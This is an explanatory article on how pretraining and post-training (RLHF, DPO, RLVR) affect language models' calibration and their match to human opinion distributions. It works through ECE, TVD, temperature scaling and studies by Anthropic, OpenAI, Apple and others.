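# Calibration and match to human opinion in base models and their post-trained versions

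## What base and post-trained models are, and how their probabilities are judged

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train the model to predict a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions, please raters or solve tasks, which produces a post-trained model, the kind used in chat assistants.

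Researchers judge the probabilities of base and post-trained models in two ways. On questions with a right answer, they check whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right. On questions of opinion, they check whether its answers are distributed across the options the way people's answers are. In many experiments, though not all, base models did better on both measures, while post-trained models were overconfident and gave answers skewed towards the views of some groups.

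### From text prediction to an assistant

In pretraining, the model predicts each token of a text in turn, and the training program adjusts the model to raise the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The resulting base model continues documents instead of replying to a user. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces George W. Bush's name, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

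*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The second set deliberately includes instructions and written-out reasoning, so a current base model has already been trained on some of the kinds of material used in post-training.

Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model with the same prediction loss, but on example requests with good replies. For *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil model, the developers counted the loss only on the replies, so that the model would learn to write answers rather than predict users' messages. Developers usually also introduce a chat format at this stage, a template that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. *Training language models to follow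 instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts, with replies written by contractors, to tune InstructGPT, an early model of this kind.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well, instead of training it to imitate examples. Ouyang and colleagues had 40 contractors rank several outputs for the same prompt, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and then adjusted the language model to raise its score from the reward model. They write that this fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than to human values in general. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, put the agreement between the contractors at 72%.

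Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) train the model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Their loss raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model before DPO. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight.

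Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. In the simplest version, an answer to a mathematics problem earns 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. RLVR has since become a standard way to train models that reason at length before answering. Olmo 3 Think, for instance, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order.

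Some developers publish the model after every stage, as the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) does, so researchers can trace a change in behaviour to the stage that caused it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Post-training made the answers worse on average, although simple classifiers could tell the two kinds of text apart from the models' internal states. Post-training improved the answers on a separate task, judging whether negated statements were true. In the two models with published stages, the change on the authorship task came during SFT, so reward is not the only possible cause when a post-trained model differs from its base.

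### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every *p* from 0 to 1, a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are correct. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence is usually the probability of the token for the chosen option, such as "B". A model can also state its confidence as a percentage in its answer, and this can differ from the token probability.

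To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence. A calibrated model gives points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one gives points below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each bin:

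ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 75 right, then gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

A model that put 67.5% confidence on every one of these 200 answers would have an ECE of zero, because 135 of them are right, but its confidence wouldn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score penalizes both this fault and miscalibration. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. The original model scores 0.225 and the constant 67.5% scores 0.219. Confidences of 75% and 60%, each given to the group of answers with that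 accuracy, would score 0.214.

Calibration figures from different studies are not always comparable. Guo and colleagues count only the confidence in the chosen answer, whereas *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) counts the probabilities of all four answer options for each test question.

Some miscalibration is easy to repair. Temperature is a number that divides a model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, and values below 1 sharpen it. Guo and colleagues found that fitting the temperature on held-out data worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets. In the example above, if each question has two options, a temperature of 2 turns 90/10 into 75/25, which matches how often the overconfident answers are correct. It also turns 60/40 into 55/45, which is slightly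 too cautious. The ECE falls from 0.075 to about 0.025, and the model's choices stay the same.

### Measuring the match to human opinion

Opinion questions have no right answer, so researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options with the shares of a human population that choose each one. The closeness of these two distributions is the model's distributional fidelity.

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If people split 50/30/20 between "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", and a model gives 90/10/0, the TVD is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.4. TVD equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, and it ignores the order of the options.

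Wasserstein distance takes the order of the answers into account by multiplying each share that moves by the number of steps it moves. Turning the human distribution into the model's means moving 0.2 one step, from "neutral" to "agree", and 0.2 two steps, from "disagree" to "agree". The distance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. Some studies divide this by the longest possible move, here two steps, which would give 0.3.

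Normalized entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads probability across the options, without comparing it to another distribution. It is −Σ *p* ln *p* divided by the natural logarithm of the number of options, and it ranges from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 1, when all options are equally likely.

| Distribution over three ordered options | TVD from people | Wasserstein distance from people | Normalized entropy |
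|---|---|---|---|
| People, 50/30/20 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Model, 90/10/0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Model, 90/0/10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Model, 20/30/50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Even split | 0.17 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The model at 20/30/50 has exactly the same entropy as the human answers, but its opinions are reversed, so a human-like spread is not enough for fidelity. The even split comes closest to people on both distances, although it contains no information about them. For this reason, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) use the even split as the zero point in *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers. Their score is 100 × (1 − TVD from people ÷ TVD between people and an even split), so 100 is a perfect match. On this question alone, the 90/10/0 model would score −140. In practice, they average the denominator over a whole dataset, since it would be zero for any question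 on which people split evenly.

### Why predicting text favours both

The prediction loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If 60% of texts continue with A at some point and 40% with B, a model that gives A the probability *q* has an average loss of −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*). This loss is lowest, at 0.673, when *q* equals the true frequency of 0.6, and it rises to 0.984 at *q* = 0.9 and 1.85 at *q* = 0.99.

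The same holds for any number of options. The average loss equals the entropy of the true distribution plus the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the options, where *p* is an option's true frequency and *q* is the model's probability for it. That sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical.

If A and B are opinions, matching their frequencies is distributional fidelity. Suppose instead that they are answers to quiz questions, and the model cannot distinguish the questions where A is right from those where B is. If the printed answer is A in 60% of such cases, the loss is again lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. That is also how often A is right, so the model is calibrated. A model that gives A 90% could reduce its loss by lowering that probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated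 on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves this link between calibration and loss as a theorem.

This argument is about average loss on fresh text. On a fixed training set, a network that already classifies nearly every example correctly can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues saw this in image classifiers, whose accuracy on new pictures improved while their probabilities got worse. Pretraining allows less of this, because a model is trained on most of its trillions of tokens only a few times at most.

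A more basic limit is that the frequencies come from the training text. People who write a lot online are not a representative sample of any population, and developers then select from what they wrote. Ettinger and colleagues drew their 6-trillion-token mix from a pool of 9 trillion tokens and repeated the documents they rated high quality. A base model could predict this mix perfectly and still fail to match the answers in a national survey.

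A claim can also be common in text but false. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. A base model that reproduces the split matches what people believe but is wrong half the time, and one purpose of post-training is to remove such errors.

### What training on rewards does instead

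In RLHF the developer maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for leaving a reference model:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, but the arithmetic is the same if it is the base model, as in what follows. Korbak and colleagues show why the penalty matters. Without it, the best solution puts all probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With it, the best solution is

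new probability = base probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO has the same optimum.

Suppose the base model splits 60/40 between answers A and B, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and the penalty strength β is 0.5. Then A's weight relative to B's grows by a factor of exp(1/0.5), about 7.39, and the weights 0.6 × 7.39 and 0.4 give a new split of about 92/8. A stronger penalty, with β at 2, gives about 71/29, while a weaker one, with β at 0.1, leaves B with almost no probability.

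Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the share of raters who prefer A is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−gap)). A reward gap of 1 therefore means that 73% of raters prefer A, which is not an extreme preference. Yet when the base model is split 60/40 and raters are split 73/27, the post-trained model is split 92/8, more lopsided than either.

If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the split stays at 60/40 whatever β is. Whether spread is lost therefore depends on whether the raters, or the reward model that stands in for them, favour one answer. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that equal rewards do not widen a narrow distribution either, because an answer that was rare in the base model stays rare even when it earns the same reward as a common one.

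Calibration suffers for a slightly different reason. In the earlier quiz example, A is right 60% of the time and the model cannot tell on which questions. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, always answering A earns 0.6 on average, while answering A 60% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The reward is therefore highest when the model always answers A, even though prediction loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 60%, and only the penalty keeps the model from always answering A. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that the penalty opposes the pressure towards a single answer without removing its source.

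Changing the reward can remove it, at least for stated confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model states a confidence with its answer and the developer subtracts the squared error of that confidence, called its Brier score, from the reward. Like prediction loss, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it is lowest on average when the confidence equals the true probability.

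Researchers often call text prediction mass-covering and reward training mode-seeking. The terms arise because KL divergence is not symmetric. Prediction training minimizes the forward direction, KL(text ‖ model). Reward training with a penalty amounts to minimizing the reverse direction, KL(model ‖ target), where the target is the optimum given above.

If the distribution to match is 50/30/20 and the model's is 90/10/0, the forward divergence is infinite, because the model gives no probability to an option that 20% of people choose. The reverse divergence is only 0.42, because an option the model never picks adds nothing to the sum. Under forward KL, a model must therefore cover every answer that occurs, while under reverse KL it can concentrate its probability on the most common ones, the modes. Developers use reverse KL in RLVR because, according to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), forward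 KL requires samples from the target, which nobody can draw efficiently.

If a model can match its target exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same point, so the direction of the divergence explains less than the labels imply. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the model's narrowness mainly to the target, which is already concentrated when β is small. Even a perfect optimizer would then produce a narrow model.

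In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) finds another cause, which applies when the model cannot match its target. With rewards of 0 and 1, the target approaches the base model filtered to its correct answers as β shrinks. In his toy example, the base model gives three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, which filtering raises to 20%, 44% and 36%. He then compares two imperfect models. The first is within a TVD of 0.07 of the filtered distribution and is correct 93% of the time. The second is 0.54 away, with 88% of its probability on a single answer, but is correct 98% of the time. Once β is small enough, the second model scores higher on the objective.

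## Anthropic and OpenAI measure their own models before and after RLHF

Much of the discussion about RLHF and calibration goes back to tests that Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 ran on their own models. Both companies found that their base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that their RLHF models were less well calibrated.

### Anthropic's base models and one RLHF model

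Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four base models ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests; MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects; and three other tests, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

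Each prompt gave a question, a list of options labelled "(A)", "(B)" and so on, and then "Answer:". The model only had to give a letter. Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial to show the model the options first. Otherwise, a model that correctly favours George Washington still divides its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer descriptions, so the probability of any one wording is too low. Calibration was poorer in BIG-Bench's default format, where the model has to write out the whole option.

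When answer options were lettered, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA and on a logic test that was difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included a few solved examples. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks, so the good calibration did not come only from easy questions.

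Small changes to the question could make calibration worse. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Adding twenty solved examples to the prompt did not help. The same model was well calibrated when asked whether a proposed answer was true or false, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. But when it judged an answer it had generated itself, with no solved examples in the prompt, its probability for "True" usually stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated.

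The researchers called their RLHF test "a quick experiment". They tested a model that Anthropic had trained from the same base models to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, as they expected after reinforcement learning, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

One temperature worked for all three tests, so RLHF had probably sharpened the model's probabilities by a similar amount on each. If the researchers had needed a separate temperature for every test, the correction would have been little use on new questions. They also pointed to an earlier Anthropic result on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. But they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

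### When one temperature can undo the damage

A single temperature restores the base model's probabilities exactly if training has, in effect, raised them all to the same power and rescaled them to add up to 1. With a power of 2.5, a 60/40 split becomes about 73/27, because 0.6^2.5 is about 0.279 and 0.4^2.5 is about 0.101. A model's raw scores, called logits, are the logarithms of its probabilities plus a constant, so raising the probabilities to the power 2.5 multiplies the logits by 2.5. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 brings back 60/40. The same temperature also restores a 90/10 split, which training would have turned into 99.6/0.4. The favoured answer never changes, so a model could become badly overconfident without losing any accuracy.

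Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe one way in which RLHF could have this effect. They propose that human raters prefer familiar-sounding text, so that the reward for an answer is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its base probability. Putting this reward into the formula for the best RLHF solution gives

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

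where β is again the penalty strength. If the answers tie on true quality, only the power remains. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the power is 2.5.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. This supports the mechanism for open-ended replies. It applies less directly to a multiple-choice test, where the options are single letters and one is better because it is correct.

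Rewarding right answers can produce nearly the same result. In the earlier quiz example, a calibrated base model gives A 60%, so answering A earns 0.2 more on average than answering B. With β at one third, the best solution is again about 73/27, and a temperature of 2.5 again brings it back to 60/40. When the base model is split 90/10, the same training gives 99/1, and the same temperature brings this back only to 86/14. This good but imperfect repair would fit Anthropic's finding, although the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

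Both calculations are idealized, since they assume that training reaches the best solution and only sharpens what the base model already favoured. If training changes which answer is most likely, no temperature can reverse it. For example, if the base model is split 40/60 between A and B, the reward for A is 1 higher, and β is 0.5, the new split is 83/17 in favour of A. A higher temperature moves it towards 50/50 but never makes B the more likely answer again. Teaching the model a new fact, correcting a misconception or making it favour the letter A could all have this effect. Sometimes the change is an improvement, since the base model may have been wrong.

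A single temperature also fails if training sharpens some kinds of answer more than others. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an open model family, found signs of this. Meta sampled 25 responses to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts at a range of temperatures. As RLHF went on, higher temperatures still produced varied poems, but the model increasingly gave the same answer to a factual question at every temperature. Meta measured variety rather than calibration, but a temperature high enough to restore variety to the factual answers would probably be too high for the poems.

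The repair still works on some newer models. In *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, had an ECE of 0.061, and the post-trained version had 0.136. Fitting a temperature on questions with known answers reduced the post-trained model's ECE to 0.027, well below the base model's. Its Brier score improved from 0.145 to 0.118, about the same as the base model's 0.117. The base model's temperature was not fitted in this way, so the repaired model's lower ECE does not mean its probabilities are more informative.

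### OpenAI's paired plots for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes calibration plots for the base model and the post-trained model on the same subset of MMLU. The plots use the probabilities of all four options for each question, not only the chosen answer. The reported ECE is 0.007 for the base model and 0.074, about ten times as high, for the post-trained model. The post-trained model's plot is labeled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

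The caption reads "The post-training hurts calibration significantly." OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, calls the base model "highly calibrated" and adds that "through our current post-training process, the calibration is reduced". The word "current" leaves open whether a different process would also reduce calibration.

Both GPT-4 ECE values look small partly because OpenAI counted every answer option, not only the one the model chose. For example, a model might put 90% on its chosen answer and divide the other 10% equally among the remaining three, but be right only 80% of the time. Its ECE is 0.10 if only the chosen answer counts, but 0.05 if all four options count, because the other three each have a gap of only 0.033 (they are given 3.3% but are right 6.7% of the time) and make up three quarters of the average. Kadavath and colleagues plotted all the options but counted only the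 top one in their ECE, which they note gives a higher figure. The two GPT-4 values can therefore be compared with each other, but not with Anthropic's.

After RLHF, GPT-4 was overconfident, and its probabilities were a worse guide to whether it was right. This did not come from a loss of knowledge, since the base and RLHF models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tried. RLHF also made GPT-4 much better at rejecting popular misconceptions, as measured by TruthfulQA, where the base model was only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

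OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method and has not released the base model, so outsiders cannot test it on other questions or check whether the damage to calibration came from reinforcement learning or an earlier stage of post-training. Anthropic's test has a similar weakness, since it also covers only one company's way of training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which reprints the GPT-4 plots, notes that they cover a multiple-choice test and not text that the model writes freely. Researchers at Apple later examined freely written text.

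### Asking the model for its confidence

Anthropic's repair requires token probabilities, which many providers did not give out in 2023, so most people who used GPT-4 or Claude that year could not apply it. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) instead asked five RLHF models to state their confidence. The test used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The models wrote short answers rather than choosing a letter, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference.

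To estimate the models' own probabilities, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. They compared this with two kinds of prompt. In the first, the model gave its best guess and a probability between 0 and 1 that it was correct. In the second, it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable. The table gives the ECE for sampling, one guess and four guesses, in that order.

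| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
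| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that stated confidence often halves the ECE. When the model gave four guesses, it did so in eight of the fifteen comparisons. With one guess, it did so in only three, all on TriviaQA, and made the ECE worse in three others. Much of the benefit therefore came from having the model consider alternatives, which also reduces overconfidence in people. Asking the model to reason step by step first did not help.

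Even with four guesses, the ECE on TruthfulQA stayed around 0.2 or higher. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, four guesses more than halved the ECE, but the Brier score, calculated after fitting a temperature, worsened from 0.156 to 0.182.

The sampling estimate is also cruder than real token probabilities, because ten samples can only give confidences in steps of 10%. Doubling the number of samples for ChatGPT made no meaningful difference, so the coarse steps probably do not explain the result. A bigger limitation is that all five models in the table are RLHF models, so the comparison cannot show whether their stated confidence is as good as the base models' probabilities were. Researchers have since tested stated confidence on newer open models, with and without the chat format.

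Tian and colleagues made one direct comparison with a base model. They used the log probabilities of Llama 2 70B and its chat version and found that RLHF generally worsened calibration, as OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Both versions are public, so other researchers can repeat this test.

### Comparisons published in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech reprinted the 2023 plots in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as evidence that base models are often calibrated (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025). They also gave their own version of the argument that prediction loss favours calibration. They noted that it provides a weaker guarantee than a low ECE, because it concerns only the total probability of the texts above a single threshold.

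They attribute overconfidence after post-training to developers optimizing models for tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They suggest that a test should state a confidence threshold *t* in its instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a model would lose 9 points for a wrong answer, so answering would raise its expected score only if it was more than 90% likely to be right.

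Newer before-and-after measurements use open models, even when company researchers make them. Nakkiran and colleagues, at Apple, compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, the ECE for one pair of models rose from 0.036 before post-training to 0.210 after it, although accuracy improved from 71% to 78%.

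Some researchers now use the base model to recalibrate its post-trained version. Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers, which can be expensive to collect. *SupportCal* (2026) instead chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. It gives less weight to some of the questions on which the two models disagree, because training may have changed the answer itself, which a temperature cannot undo. *BaseCal* (2026) also relies on signals from the base model. On Olmo 2 7B, its linear method gave better-calibrated confidence than the alternatives after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR.

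Post-training does not always make calibration worse. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared models that reason at length with their non-reasoning counterparts on TriviaQA, using ten samples per question. One model trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.120, against 0.146 for its base. ECE was higher than the counterpart's by 0.073 and 0.015 in two models trained with SFT alone, and by 0.042 in one trained with reinforcement learning alone. The choice or order of stages may not explain these results, because the models were few and had different starting points and training data.

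## Apple's test of confidence in free-text answers

In most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests, the model answered by picking a letter, which is a single token. In ordinary use, a model replies in its own words and can phrase the same answer in many ways. In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple published tests of whether models are calibrated over the meanings of such replies. They also proposed a reason why training on single tokens could produce this kind of calibration, and used that reason to predict where calibration would fail.

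### Confidence as agreement in meaning

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia 50 times. The model names Canberra in 35 replies, with wording that ranges from the bare name to a full sentence, and Sydney in the other 15. The replies are grouped by meaning, so the model's answer is Canberra and its confidence is 35/50, or 70%. If the model is calibrated over meanings, the largest group's answer is right on 70% of the questions where that group holds 70% of the replies.

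Grouping answers by meaning removes the problem of varied wording, which Kadavath and colleagues avoided by labeling the answer options with letters. Tian and colleagues had used a similar measure with ten samples, but only on RLHF models.

Nakkiran and colleagues put five solved examples in every prompt and sampled 50 replies to each at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For most of the mathematics questions, a program extracted the final answers and compared them. For the other questions, the post-trained version of Qwen3-14B reduced each reply to its core answer and then judged whether pairs of replies agreed. The measured confidence is too low if Qwen3-14B mistakenly splits one answer into two groups, and too high if it merges different answers.

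The measured share is also somewhat noisy. With fifty samples and a true share of 70%, it is typically off by about 6 percentage points, although the researchers used up to 10,000 questions per dataset. They report a smoothed ECE, which replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences. They chose a smoothing width that makes the values roughly comparable to an ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

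### The theorem: miscalibration leaves room to lower the loss

A model might be right on only 60% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. The probability of a reply is the probability of its group times the probability of that wording within the group, and the loss on a correct reply is the negative logarithm of this product. The model could therefore lower the probability of the largest group from 70% to 60% without changing how it words anything.

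Lowering the largest group's probability from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the loss by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.6), or 0.154 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), if that group is right. If it is wrong, the loss falls by ln(0.4 ÷ 0.3), or 0.288 nats. The group is right 60% of the time, so the average loss falls by 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154, about 0.023 nats per question. To make the change, the model multiplies the probability of every reply in the group by 0.643, which reduces the group's total from 0.7 to 0.45. The other replies still total 0.3, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives a 60/40 split.

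Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no reweighting of this kind lowers its average loss. A reweighting may use a different factor at each level of confidence, but it must apply the same factor to every reply in the largest group. The proof uses the rate at which the loss changes as the logarithm of the factor starts to increase from zero. This rate equals confidence minus accuracy, here 0.1. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small step in one direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, no change to the factor lowers the loss, because the loss is a convex function of that logarithm.

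The theorem holds for any model and any way of grouping replies, even a meaningless one such as by first letter. The model can also be inaccurate. If it is right on a quarter of the questions and 25% confident on all of them, reweighting cannot lower its loss, although learning more facts would lower it a great deal.

An approximate version covers models that are close to calibrated. For the loss used in pretraining, the possible reduction in loss is at least twice the square of the calibration error. For an error of 0.1, this minimum is 0.02 nats, not far below the 0.023 in the example. A model that is 62% confident and right 60% of the time loses only about 0.0008 nats per question, so training on this loss does very little to correct errors of that size.

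### The conjecture: pretraining uses up the easy gains

The theorem does not show that any actual model is calibrated. It extends work by Błasiok, Gopalan, Nakkiran and colleagues, who proved a similar equivalence for yes/no predictions in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023). They also showed that minimizing the loss does not always produce calibration.

Their counterexample is logistic regression, which fits a single S-shaped curve to the data. They spread one class evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3. The correct probability is 50% between −1 and 1, and the class is certain outside that range. The best-fitting curve rises gradually through the middle, so its probabilities are wrong, and an S-shaped curve cannot form the steps needed to correct them.

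A deep network could make such a correction with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect that a correction this simple would no longer improve a well-trained network, though they present this as a heuristic. Nakkiran and colleagues assume the same of base models. In support, they cite a 2024 proof by Błasiok and others that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks leaves none of those corrections useful. The theorem concerns networks that reach the minimum, and nobody has shown that pretraining reaches it.

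Like the earlier argument about prediction loss, the assumption concerns text the model was not trained on. The researchers consider it reasonable because developers of language models monitor the loss on such text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often do not.

A language model faces a further difficulty, because it has to make the correction one token at a time. In the Canberra example, suppose that the first token is "Canberra" with a probability of 35%, "The" with 50% and "Sydney" with 15%, and that 70% of the replies beginning with "The" go on to name Canberra. Canberra's total is then 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 70%. To bring it down to 60%, the model has to multiply the probability of each first token by

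1 − 0.357 × (chance that a reply beginning with this token ends in the largest group)

and rescale. The factors are 0.643 for "Canberra", 0.75 for "The" and 1 for "Sydney", which gives new probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. After "The", the model has to keep adjusting later tokens until 60% of those replies name Canberra. The total is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 60%.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a formula of this form works at every position in a reply. A small addition to the model can apply it if the model can already estimate, before the first token and at each later point, how likely its reply is to end in the largest group. To do this, the model has to predict its own answer, not the correct one. The proof covers only whether a network could easily represent the correction. They argue by analogy that the network would also learn it during pretraining.

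A model could be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on mathematics, yet look calibrated on a mixture of the two. To be calibrated on each, it must also be able to tell the two kinds of question apart and have seen enough similar text in pretraining. The researchers consider this plausible for the datasets they chose, but not for TruthfulQA, whose questions involve common misconceptions. Anthropic's largest base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA with lettered options. The theory allows this result but does not explain it.

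### Base models that answer directly

Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions: base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, training on rewards or preferences can break this calibration, and so can reasoning step by step before answering. They acknowledge that others had made versions of these predictions, and describe their contribution as a single explanation for all three.

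The test consisted of over 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used four datasets. GSM8K contains school math word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level math problems. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, and those in SimpleQA were selected to be hard for OpenAI's models. Depending on the prompt, the models had to give a word or phrase, a complete sentence or, in mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer.

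Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. In Anthropic's multiple-choice tests, by contrast, calibration improved with size. A small model that knows few of the answers can still be calibrated over meanings if its 50 replies are spread across many different meanings.

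Asking for a full sentence instead of a word made little difference. The researchers deliberately varied the sentence structure of their examples so that the models would word the same answer in different ways. This result fits the theory, since a model can predict that it will name Canberra without predicting the exact wording.

### Post-trained models

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. On the competition problems, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 when they answered directly. The post-trained versions had errors from about 0.10 to 0.95, depending on the style of answer. An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model nearly always gives the same answer and is nearly always wrong, so problems with the answer format may have contributed. Qwen models sometimes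 reasoned at length when asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded those replies.

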